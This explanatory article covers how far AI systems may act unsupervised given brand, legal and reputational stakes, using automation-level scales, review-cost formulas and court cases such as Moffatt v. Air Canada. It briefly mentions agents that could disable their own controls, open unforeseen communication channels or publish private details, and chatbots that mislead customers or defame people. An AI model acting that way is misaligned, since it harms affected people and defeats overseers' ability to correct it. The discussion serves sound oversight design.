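# Risk-based levels of automation: matching what AI may do unsupervised to brand, legal and reputational stakes

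## What does it mean to match automation to risk?

Risk-based automation means deciding how much an AI system may do on its own based on the harm a mistake could cause. Organisations that let AI write, publish or act for them use this approach to divide work between the system and their staff. Engineers who studied remote-controlled undersea vehicles were already grading automation in steps in the 1970s.

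Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances uses one AI system across the whole business. The system drafts a web shop description of a new kettle and answers a customer who wants a refund for a toaster. Then the company learns that one of its pressure cookers has burned a child, and the press office asks the same system for a statement. The company has to decide which of these texts may go out before anyone there has read them.

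The system may write equally well in all three cases, but the consequences of a mistake differ. Most managers would release the kettle description and perhaps look at it the next day, since a wrong colour only needs correcting. The refund reply is harder to decide, because a message confirming a standard refund can probably go out unreviewed, but one promising money the company does not owe may bind it to pay. Hardly anyone would release the statement about the burn unread, because a careless admission of fault, or one cold sentence about the child, stays in the newspapers whatever the company publishes afterwards.

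Matching automation to risk means that the more harm an action could do, the less an AI system should do without a person's approval.

Automated content is text, images, audio or video, including chatbot replies, that an AI system produces, alters or releases for an organisation. An agent is an AI system that also takes actions through tools, such as sending a message or changing a customer record. Stakes are the size of the loss if something goes wrong, and risk combines the stakes with the probability of the error. Permitted autonomy is the most an organisation authorises a system to do alone for a given kind of action, which may be far less than the system can do. A risk tier is a class of actions with similar risk that share the same limits and checks.

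### Automation as a scale

Matching automation to risk requires a scale, because "less" automation has no meaning if a task is either automated or manual. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) supplied the scale that later writers cite most, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on robot arms and vehicles for the seabed. Divers were reaching depths where the work became too dangerous, and nobody yet knew how to build a fully autonomous robot to replace them. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a computer handles short stretches of work under restricted conditions while a person monitors it from a distance, reprograms it or takes over. With one system from the same laboratory, an operator could teach a robot arm to unscrew a nut, start the routine by pressing a button, and take back control by pulling on the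 control stick.

Between manual work and full automation, Sheridan and Verplank distinguished ten levels. In simplified wording they are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts alone.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
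6. The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides everything, acts, and disregards the person.

For anyone who publishes, the important step is from level 5, where the system acts only if a person approves, to level 6, where it acts unless a person objects. If a press office doesn't check its inbox for a day, it publishes nothing at level 5 and everything at level 6, though both look like human oversight on an organisation chart.

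The ten levels mainly grade who has the last word. They barely cover collaboration between person and computer, and critics object that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. For example, a tool that flags unsupported claims in a draft adds automation but also gives the editor more control over the text.

Most jobs also have several parts, which a single number can't describe separately. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can set a separate level of automation for each. In the toaster case, the system first collects the customer's message and the order record (acquisition). It then checks whether the purchase falls within the return period (analysis),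 picks a refund, a repair or a refusal (choice), and sends the reply and the money (execution). The company can automate the first two almost completely and still require a staff member to make the choice.

The 2000 model also gave designers primary and secondary criteria for choosing a level of automation. The primary criteria are the level's effects on the mental workload of the people who work with the system, their situation awareness (their grasp of what is going on), their complacency and the skills they lose without practice. The secondary criteria include the reliability of the automation, the ease of fitting it into the wider system, and the risks that follow from its decisions and actions. A level that keeps staff alert and competent can therefore still be too high if a mistaken action would do too much harm. If the appliance company's system were equally reliable at choosing a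 photograph of the kettle and at deciding whether to deny liability for the burn, the consequences alone would justify a lower level for the liability decision.

Parasuraman and colleagues treated consequences as one consideration among several and ranked them behind the effects on human performance. The rule that companies now apply to AI content puts consequences first. That ordering neglects the observation the 2000 paper starts from, that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. A copywriter whose texts now come from a machine checks texts instead of writing them, which calls for different skills.

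### Five roles for the person

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) updated the scale for systems built on large language models. They define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each of their five levels after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They consider the level a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is.

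In the example, the same agent, with the same tools on the same computer, receives the same request at every level, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the user's control over the plan of work changes, and it decreases from one level to the next. A user who is an operator makes the plan and calls on the agent for help along the way. A collaborator gets a draft plan from the agent, edits it directly and can take over any step. A consultant can only ask for changes, after which the agent produces a new plan. An approver sees the plan for information, and the agent interrupts only when it needs a password, cannot get past an obstacle or reaches an action that requires consent. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

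In a content department the roles might look like this:

| Role | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | A press officer writes the accident statement and asks for a shorter second paragraph |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the writing | A marketer and the agent each draft parts of a buying guide in one document |
| Consultant | Gives direction and feedback while the agent does the work | The agent writes a series of newsletters and checks topics and tone with the editor |
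| Approver | Settles what the agent cannot or may not settle alone | The agent answers refund requests and waits for consent above a set sum |
| Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | The agent rewrites thousands of product descriptions overnight |

Feng and colleagues match these roles to stakes largely as the principle would predict. They think the operator role suits high-stakes work that demands expertise, where errors are expensive or a user's absence would raise legal and accountability questions. The approver role suits tasks with many small decisions, none of which does much damage if it is wrong. They suspect that the observer role's risks outweigh its benefits in most cases, with two exceptions. The first is a closed environment, such as a simulation, which fits the principle because the agent's actions can't affect the outside world and the stakes are therefore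 lower. The second is material so complex that people cannot follow it and would introduce errors by intervening. This exception conflicts with the principle, since such material may carry very high stakes. The essay uses worked illustrations and reports no experiment, so its pairing of roles with stakes is a reasoned proposal that still needs testing.

An agent at the approver level asks only about obstacles and consequential actions. A content team could misread "approver" as meaning that somebody signs off every item, which is a stricter arrangement called review before release. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. If the toaster customer mentions in passing that the toaster caught fire, her message is no longer a routine refund request. An agent that still handles it as routine will send a reply that no approver sees.

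Limiting what the agent can reach is another way to contain it. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but has only a calculator has high autonomy and very little agency. The appliance company could likewise let its chatbot answer customers unsupervised without giving it access to the payment system. The chatbot could still promise a refund, and the wording of that promise would remain a risk.

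### In, on and out of the loop

Practitioners often compress these scales into three phrases. A person is in the loop when nothing takes effect until that person acts, as with the accident statement. A person on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in to stop it. People are out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene before the effect occurs. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a person is in the loop at the first five levels and on the loop at level 6, where they can veto the action. From level 7 upwards, the category depends on whether someone can still halt the action after learning of it, and at level 10 nobody can.

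How much harm a person "on the loop" can prevent depends on how much time they have to intervene. Someone watching a campaign build up over a week can stop it halfway, but if an agent sends a thousand emails a minute, a stop button protects only the later recipients. Sampled review, in which staff check a share of the items after release, leaves people out of the loop for any single item but lets them correct the output as a whole. Monitoring has been an uncomfortable role for decades. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs that gave operators very high levels of responsibility and very little to do.

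### Three kinds of risk

Different kinds of harm to the company itself need different people to judge them. Brand risk is the chance that content doesn't fit what the company wants to stand for, and so makes it less appealing to customers. Legal risk is the chance that content or an action leads to liability, a penalty or a binding commitment. Reputational risk is the chance that customers, regulators, investors or the public lose trust in the company.

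Suppose a maker of greeting cards, known for hand-drawn illustrations, runs a holiday advertisement with AI-generated pictures. It holds every licence it needs, makes no false claim and labels the pictures as the law requires, so the legal risk is close to nil. Many customers still resent the advertisement because they bought the cards for the drawing, and some of them buy elsewhere that year. The brand has lost appeal, although the company broke no rule and gave no one reason to think it dishonest. If it had assured customers a month earlier that people drew everything it published, it would also have lost their trust, which is reputational harm. If it had also repeated that assurance in the advertisement, it might face a complaint for misleading consumers, and the legal risk would no longer be negligible.

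A lawyer's approval therefore settles one of the three questions. The example also suggests that some advertising decisions are riskier to automate than is commonly assumed. *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* places online advertising among the problems that firms have already largely automated, because each error does little harm compared with the benefits. That is plausible when a banner is shown to the wrong person, but much less so when the picture on the banner is wrong, because everyone who sees it will connect it with the company.

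### Tiers for actions and tiers for AI models

The phrase "risk tier" is also used in AI regulation and safety policy. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) define tiers for advanced AI as categories of expected harm that specify in advance which safeguards and responses apply to systems at each level. These tiers classify whole systems. They are meant to make AI companies identify dangers and plan for them, and to let the public see how much risk society is accepting. Caputo and colleagues add that organisations have drawn such tiers in different and sometimes incompatible ways.

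A company deciding what may go out without human review is classifying individual actions or pieces of content, rather than whole systems. The appliance maker's system would get a single rating in any classification of systems, but its kettle description, refund reply and accident statement belong in three different action tiers. A modest model that would not be classed as dangerous under any safety policy can still publish a ruinous admission of fault.

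Classifying by system can also misjudge how much a person's approval reduces risk. Feng and colleagues note that developers' safety frameworks, including those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the time of their essay, set thresholds by whether a system can complete certain tasks autonomously. They compare an agent that earns money entirely by itself with one that first needs a single click of approval. Only the first would meet such a threshold, but the two pose similar risks if the user is willing to click. They propose an autonomy certificate, in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The appliance company could use such a certificate to set its agent's maximum autonomy, but it would still have to sort the agent's tasks by risk and allow much less autonomy for the accident statement.

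## Why should permitted autonomy fall as the stakes rise?

Checking a text costs a company about the same whether or not the text matters, but a mistake in an important text costs far more. An editor at the appliance company needs roughly as long to read a kettle description as a short accident statement. If she catches an error in the description, she saves the company a correction. In the statement she may save it a lawsuit. The argument for lowering permitted autonomy as the stakes rise builds on that difference, and it has four premises:

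1. An AI system makes mistakes in some share of its items, and nobody knows beforehand which ones.
2. A person who checks an item before release catches some of those mistakes.
3. The cost of the check stays the same as the stakes rise, or at least rises more slowly than they do.
4. The loss that a caught mistake would have caused rises with the stakes.

If all four hold, checking saves the company money above a certain level of stakes and loses it money below that level. In practice, the cost of checking also rises somewhat with the stakes, because the company will want a lawyer to read the accident statement and lawyers charge more than editors. The argument still holds as long as the possible loss grows faster than the cost of checking.

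### The cost formula

Let p be the probability that an item contains an error, L the loss if the error gets out, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. An item that goes out unreviewed costs the company p × L on average. A reviewed item costs c, plus p × (1 − d) × L for the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × d × L > c.

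*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, derives the same condition in a different form. A company can skip the review if the probability that an entry is correct is at least 1 − r − c/L, where r is the probability that an error remains after review, c is the cost of a review and L is the cost of a mistake. If r is 0.8% and a review costs €4, the company can skip the review at 95.2% certainty when a mistake would cost €100, but it needs 98.8% when a mistake would cost €1,000. A company that uses one confidence threshold for everything will review trivial items too often or serious ones too rarely.

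Software designers reasoned this way long before language models. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, weighed the expected harms and benefits, and then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead. Horvitz showed that acting has a higher expected value than not acting only when the probability that the user wants the action is above a threshold. If B is the harm of an unwanted action and G is the gain from a wanted one, the threshold is B / (B + G). It is 50% when harm and gain are equal, and 99% when the harm is 99 times the gain.

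### An example with invented figures

Suppose the appliance company's system makes a mistake in 2% of its texts, a reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes, and each review costs €4. Review is then worth its cost when a mistake would lose the company more than about €333, since 0.02 × 0.6 × €333 is about €4. If a mistake would cost €50, the company spends €4 on review to avoid an average loss of €0.60. If it would cost €2,000, the same €4 avoids an average loss of €24.

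The company can also have a person write the text from the start. Suppose this costs €60 more than an AI draft with review, and human writers make a mistake in 0.5% of their texts. The reviewer misses 40% of the 2% of AI drafts that contain a mistake, so 0.8% of reviewed drafts are still wrong. Human writing thus lowers the error rate by 0.3 percentage points, which is worth the extra €60 once a mistake would cost more than €20,000.

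| Loss if the text is wrong | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below about €333 | The AI system writes and releases without review |
| About €333 to €20,000 | The AI system writes and a person reviews before release |
| Above €20,000 | A person writes |

Permitted autonomy falls from each of these three bands to the next as the stakes rise, but the boundaries between them depend entirely on the inputs.

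| Error rate of the AI system | Share of errors caught | Review pays above | Human writing wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | about €333 | €20,000 |
| 1% | 60% | about €667 | never |
| 2% | 20% | €1,000 | about €5,450 |

Halving the system's error rate doubles the review threshold and removes the human-written band. A reviewed AI draft is then wrong in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.5% for a human writer, and costs less, so no loss is large enough to justify writing by hand. A weak reviewer catches fewer mistakes, so review becomes worthwhile only at a higher loss and human writing at a lower one, which narrows the middle band. If reviewers caught fewer than about 5% of mistakes, the middle band would vanish and the company should switch directly from unreviewed release to human writing once the potential loss reaches about €4,270.

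Stakes alone therefore do not determine the level of autonomy. In the table, a text with €500 at stake needs review in the first row but not in the other two. Higher stakes never justify more autonomy when the other inputs stay the same, but in real tasks they rarely do. For example, a system that copies a statutory safety warning from a database may make fewer mistakes than one that writes jokes for a newsletter, even though the warning matters more.

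The inputs also affect one another. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or rushed approval requests can lower the quality of review. If the company sends a thousand kettle descriptions a week through its press office, and the extra reading cuts the catch rate from 60% to 20%, each review of a text with €5,000 at stake avoids €20 of loss instead of €60. Releasing trivial items unread therefore helps reviewers catch errors in the serious ones. The simple formula leaves out this reason for tiers.

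Reviewers can also waste time on risks they can't reduce. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) recommends ranking items by the probability of error, the impact, the effort of checking and whether an intervention can help. In its test with a limited review budget, this ranking performed about the same as ranking by risk alone on one measure of wrong answers and better on another, but the second result depends on assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix. The advice is still sensible. A press officer can't verify the engineering claim in an accident statement, so the company should send that sentence to an engineer.

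### Many small items with one fault

The formula treats each item separately, which can mislead a company that publishes in bulk. Suppose the system writes 10,000 product descriptions and each mistake costs €20. Reviewing a description costs €4 and avoids an average loss of 24 cents, so by the formula, the company should release them all unread. That is good advice if the mistakes are scattered, because about 200 descriptions will be wrong at a total cost of about €4,000, while reviewing everything would cost €40,000.

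Now suppose the mistakes have one common cause, such as a misread table that makes the system call every product dishwasher-safe. If the chance of such a fault is 2%, the average loss is still €4,000, but the company now has a 98% chance of losing nothing and a 2% chance of losing €200,000 at once. The actual loss from such a fault would probably be higher, since a regulator or newspaper that would ignore one wrong description may well take an interest in ten thousand.

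A shared fault also makes checking much more valuable, because finding it in one description reveals it in all of them. The first check before release avoids an expected loss of 2% × 60% × €200,000, or €2,400, and costs €4. If each further check had an independent 60% chance of catching what the earlier ones missed, the seventh would still avoid almost €10 of expected loss and the eighth slightly less than €4. In that case, the company should check seven descriptions, for €28. But readers who don't know the products will tend to miss the same fault, so it makes sense to give a few of the seven to someone from the engineering department.

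Errors can spread as well as repeat. For example, an unreviewed chatbot may answer customers from the faulty descriptions, and an unreviewed newsletter may then quote the chatbot. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with an expected harm per action that starts at h and grows with the share of unreviewed actions. Without spreading, the best policy is to review everything if h exceeds the cost of a review, c, and nothing otherwise. With spreading at a rate β, the best share of unreviewed actions can lie between none and all, at (c − h) / (2βh). If h is 30% of the review cost and β is 1.5, the company should leave about 78% of actions unreviewed and check the other 22%, even though no single action looks worth checking. The numbers depend on the assumed parameters, but because errors can spread, even a low-stakes tier needs some checks.

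Reviewers may not choose to check only part of a draft on their own. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave AI reviewers, all running on a single model, drafts with twelve figures each and told them how often to expect errors. Almost every reviewer checked either nothing or everything, switching near the error rate at which the costs broke even, although partial checks would have had some value. The result isn't direct evidence about people, but a company that hands its checking to an AI system should specify the sample size.

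### Delay that does harm itself

Holding an item for review before release can itself cause harm. While a warning to stop using a pressure cooker whose lid can burst open waits for approval, somebody may cook with it. A kettle description can wait without harm. If w is the expected harm from waiting, review is worthwhile only when p × d × L exceeds c + w.

Higher stakes can then count against review. Suppose a faulty warning and a late warning would lead to equally bad burns, and that holding the warning overnight carries a 2% chance of such a burn. The overnight review removes a 1.2% chance of a faulty warning but adds a 2% chance of harm from delay, so it increases the expected harm however large L is. The company can avoid this trade-off by having lawyers approve a standard warning before any accident, letting the system fill in the model number, and keeping someone on call to read it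 within minutes.

Some services leave no time even for that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends human involvement where wrong decisions can do significant harm, but says it is often impractical, for instance in chat applications with millions of users. A company running such a service can still lower L by limiting what the system may do. For example, it can let the chatbot explain the refund rules but not promise a refund.

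### A system more accurate than its reviewer

Reviewers can introduce errors into correct texts, as when an editor wrongly changes the cooker's release time from 15 minutes to 5. If p is the system's error rate, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and f is the probability that she spoils a correct text, review reduces errors only when p × d is greater than (1 − p) × f. With a 2% error rate and a 60% catch rate, she may spoil at most about 1.2% of correct texts. If the system's error rate falls to 0.1%, that limit drops to about 0.06%. Above the limit, review does more harm than good whatever the stakes, and the harm grows as the stakes rise.

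An editor who is less accurate than the AI system can still be useful, because she may know something it lacks, for example that a supplier changed a part last week. In the mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person who weighs the system's advice correctly always adds something to the decision. But a person who overlooks how far the system's information overlaps with her own counts the same evidence twice, and past some level of AI capability the system does better alone. The practical answer is to have reviewers check what they know better than the system and discourage them from rewriting the rest.

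A stronger model can be a cheaper safeguard than a reviewer. *Counting the Bandages* compared a stronger model working alone with a smaller model whose drafts were reviewed. Neither approach let an error through in 20 sets of documents, though that is too few to reveal rare errors. The smaller model with review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

### Losses too rare to estimate

A company can measure the error rate of its product descriptions within a week, but not that of its accident statements if it publishes only two a year. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* shows that a company needs about 2,995 independent, error-free cases to be 95% confident that an error rate is below 0.1%. At the same confidence level, twenty error-free accident statements, which would take ten years to publish, are still compatible with an error rate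 of almost 14%. Similar cases provide less evidence, so 3,000 invoices from one supplier's template may be much weaker evidence than 3,000 unrelated invoices.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that agents earn autonomy through demonstrated reliability, with fewer approvals as their record improves. Routine, low-stakes work builds such a record quickly. Where serious actions are rare, the company has little evidence of reliability for the actions whose mistakes would do the most harm, and so little reason to relax its approvals. This argument for limiting autonomy as the stakes rise applies regardless of what a review costs.

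When neither p nor L can be estimated, multiplying two guesses gives a false sense of precision. The paper on financial documents proposes acceptance gates for critical errors. The process owner sets a maximum error rate, and the system may work unsupervised only if the upper end of the statistical estimate of its error rate is below that maximum. A good average score cannot compensate for failing a gate. Otherwise, thousands of correct product names could outweigh a few wrong safety instructions. A strict gate will also keep some reliable systems under review, so the company will pay for some reviews it doesn't need.

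### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers want an upper limit on autonomy whatever the result of the cost calculation. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used descriptions of agents from products, industry surveys, news reports and research to identify 14 values that agents can serve or damage, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. They then examined how each value is affected at five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a model only produces output for a program that people wrote. At the next three levels, it chooses which path the program takes, then which tools to use, then which steps to repeat. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code beyond predefined constraints, and Mitchell and colleagues call only this level fully autonomous.

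The paper concludes that risks to people rise as users give up control. An inaccurate model that only prints text produces a wrong sentence. If it also chooses tools, it may choose the wrong one, and over many steps one error leads to the next. At the first four levels, developers can still block all communication with outsiders, for example, because they control which code the agent can reach. An agent that writes its own code could create a way to communicate that they did not foresee. As a historical warning, the paper cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

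Mitchell and colleagues base their analysis on a structured reading of sources and do not measure how often harm occurs at each level. They also find that some benefits, such as efficiency and assistance to users, grow with autonomy. They recommend preferring semi-autonomous agents because they judge that the top level adds grave risks and no clear benefit. An agent that sends press statements through a fixed publishing tool without anyone's approval writes no code, so it falls below the level they reject. Their limit would not stop the appliance company from automating its accident statements, so the company still needs a rule based on stakes.

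Advocates of full autonomy expect it to offset human error and irrationality, or to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even a very general AI system should remain under some human control. Others object that keeping a human involved slows progress. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) respond in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* that removing people makes them redundant and takes away their sense of worth. This is a serious concern about work, but it does not show that keeping people involved is safer.

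Sources also disagree about how long the limit should last. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) opposes fully autonomous agents in complex settings for now, so its position could change when the systems improve. Adewumi and colleagues reject any expiry date because some of their reasons for the limit, such as the ethical dilemmas an agent may face, do not disappear with better technology. The cost formula supports the time-limited view for ordinary business tasks, since a lower p raises the threshold for review. The formula is less useful for an agent that could disable its own controls, because the company could then no longer correct a mistaken estimate.

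Feng and colleagues suggest that developers could set a capable agent's autonomy low instead of accepting a ban. Both that proposal and the semi-autonomous agents of the 2025 paper rely on a person able to oversee the agent. Two of the 2025 paper's authors have since questioned that reliance. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI systems weakens the judgement and skill that oversight requires. If they are right, d in the formula would fall the longer the arrangement runs. They still want human oversight, with working conditions that keep overseers capable, such as breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI.

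### Losses that fall on other people

A company that puts only its own brand, legal and reputational losses into the formula will underrate any harm it does not pay for. Suppose the appliance company's chatbot gives cooking instructions, and a wrong answer costs the company €150 on average because few customers complain. Reviewing each answer costs €4 and avoids an average of €1.80 in company losses, so the company leaves the chatbot unsupervised. If the average wrong answer also costs the customer €1,000 in injuries and damage, review avoids €13.80 in total losses per answer and is well worth the €4.

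Courts and regulators close part of this gap when they make companies compensate victims or pay fines. They can't close it where victims never learn what caused the harm, or where each loses too little to complain. Some victims are not customers. Mitchell and colleagues describe an agent that uses its access to a user's phone conversations and social media accounts to publish intimate details about people who never agreed to its use. A company should therefore count L as the loss to everyone affected. The paper on financial documents would have business, control and risk owners define the losses. People in those roles normally work for the company, so somebody has to speak for the customers when losses are estimated.

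Even when a company counts everyone's losses, the result can be unfair. If unreviewed answers save €400,000 a year and lead to one serious burn that the company values at €300,000, the company would still release them. The person with the burn receives none of the savings and did not agree to the risk. A maximum error rate for answers that could injure someone, which no saving may override, protects that person better than placing a higher value on the injury. The rate can't be zero, because human writers make mistakes too. Concern for others also doesn't always call for more review. A customer who asks on Saturday night whether a hissing cooker is safe, and gets an approved reply on Monday, is left at risk in the meantime, and the company's accounts do not show that.

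## What can a mistake in automated content cost?

Mistakes in automated content have cost one airline a few hundred dollars in damages and one consulting firm part of its fee. Claimants in pending lawsuits are seeking more than $100 million. The small sums are more reliable because a tribunal or a client has settled them, while most of the large ones are allegations no court has tested.

### An airline's chatbot and a refund of C$650.88

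The best-known case resembles the toaster refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people who travel because a close relative has died. Its chatbot told Moffatt that someone who had already travelled could still get the reduced fare by sending in a form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, where the airline stated that it did not accept claims after the trip.

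Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days and sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the link. Air Canada offered a C$200 coupon but no refund, so Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's online small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

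The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on it. The link did not help Air Canada either, since customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

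Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and resulting damage. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages for the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The decision contains two C$10 addition errors, and by its own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.

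A company that takes reasonable care has a defence against a claim of this kind. The tribunal didn't specify how much care would have been enough, and Air Canada didn't tell it how the chatbot worked. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman described the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to the appliance company's refund replies. If the chatbot had misled 1,000 travellers in the same way, the airline would owe about C$650,000.

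### False statements about people and companies

Defamation law lets people and companies claim compensation for false statements that damage their reputation. In late 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that an unusual number of customers were cancelling. According to Bensinger in *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?*, the customers told them that Google searches had shown the company had settled with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the company. The claim came from the AI-written summary above Google's search results.

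Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. According to its complaint, none of the many sources cited in the summary contained the accusation, and one customer ended a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive had explained that the story was false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, and three months later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, according to *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a deadline for moving it. That ruling was only procedural, so whether Google will have to pay is still undecided.

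Wolf River's claim is stronger than most because the company is apparently not a public figure and can point to lost contracts. The radio host Mark Walters had less evidence of harm when he sued OpenAI after a journalist received a false answer from ChatGPT that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court dismissed his suit in May 2025, partly because the journalist had distrusted the answer and quickly found it was wrong.

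Companies often hope that a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" will protect them, but the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss a defamation case in which Google made that argument, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The conservative commentator Robby Starbuck says Google's AI products invented sexual assault allegations and a criminal record for him. The court said it could not judge the warnings without knowing who had seen which one, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026). Delaware lets a case proceed if the alleged facts are merely conceivable, so the decision is little indication of Starbuck's chances at trial. Google's argument may still succeed once it has produced the warnings.

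German courts have gone further, though they disagree with one another. In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI summaries that tied two publishers to fraud, although none of the linked sources supported the claim. The judges rejected Google's argument that users could check the links because the summary read as a complete statement in itself, much as the Canadian tribunal had reasoned. In September a court in Aachen followed Munich after Google's AI attributed another man's criminal proceedings to a local doctor. The court threatened fines of up to €250,000 per violation. In a trademark dispute in June, however, a Berlin court had treated such summaries as a format for search results and not as Google's own statements. No higher court has resolved the conflict. According to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, Google announced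 an appeal in the Munich case and then reportedly settled it.

How a company handles complaints can matter as much as the original error. Public figures who sue for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. For AI output, this depends on what the company knew rather than on the system's state of mind, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) pointed out when Starbuck alleged that Google had kept publishing false statements after its executives and lawyers learned of them. James Keene, an author who says he once worked undercover for the FBI, makes a similar allegation in an amended complaint of October 2026. He says Google's summaries kept making false claims about him, including that he was serving a life sentence, long after he had told the company they were wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends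 Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) notes that none of this has been proven. An organisation that releases text unreviewed therefore needs a way to withdraw it quickly when somebody complains.

By late 2025 no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in techyes' *Google robby starbuck defamation lawsuit ai chatbot*. Meta had settled an earlier suit by Robby Starbuck and hired him as an adviser. That record should not reassure the appliance company much. Google can at least argue that its summaries only repeat what other websites say, but if the appliance company posts an AI-written comparison that falsely accuses a competitor of selling cookers that explode, it has published the accusation under its own name.

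### Advertising, copyright and likeness

Advertisers are generally responsible for their claims, no matter who or what drafts them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading advertisement even if the advertiser did not intend to deceive anyone. If an AI system writes that a kettle boils in 30 seconds when it takes three minutes, the company cannot pass the complaint on to the system's supplier.

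The supplier of the AI tool may sometimes be liable too. In *Bouck v. Meta*, victims of an investment fraud sued Meta over advertisements on its platforms. They said the fraudsters had used Meta's AI tool, which generated further false text and pictures from their basic message. Section 230, a provision of American law, normally protects platforms from liability for what users post. In March 2026 the court refused to apply that protection at that stage because, on the victims' account, Meta had created some of the false statements itself. The court later dismissed the case on the unrelated ground that federal securities law took precedence, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026).

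In the March ruling, the judge also thought that "even a cursory look" at the advertisements would have raised suspicion of fraud. Meta replied that software, not a person, had screened them. The judge found this "confounding", since Meta itself had chosen to screen them that way. Other companies that choose to do without human review should expect a court to question that decision.

Copyright is different because an infringement may not be visible in the text or picture itself. A system can produce an image that closely copies a photograph from its training data, and an editor who has never seen the photograph will approve it. Under US law, infringement does not have to be intentional. If the photographer registered the work in time, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for that work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Some suppliers promise to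 cover such claims for their business customers, usually on conditions such as leaving the built-in filters on, but the company still has to withdraw any campaign that used the image.

Using a person's face or voice can also lead to a legal claim, even if no protected work is copied. In the 1980s an advertising agency hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler in a car commercial after Midler had declined. An appeals court let her sue, and a jury awarded her $400,000 against the agency. A voice generator can now make the same imitation cheaply, and may produce one that nobody asked for, which an editor can stop only if she recognises the voice.

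### A report that the client had already paid for

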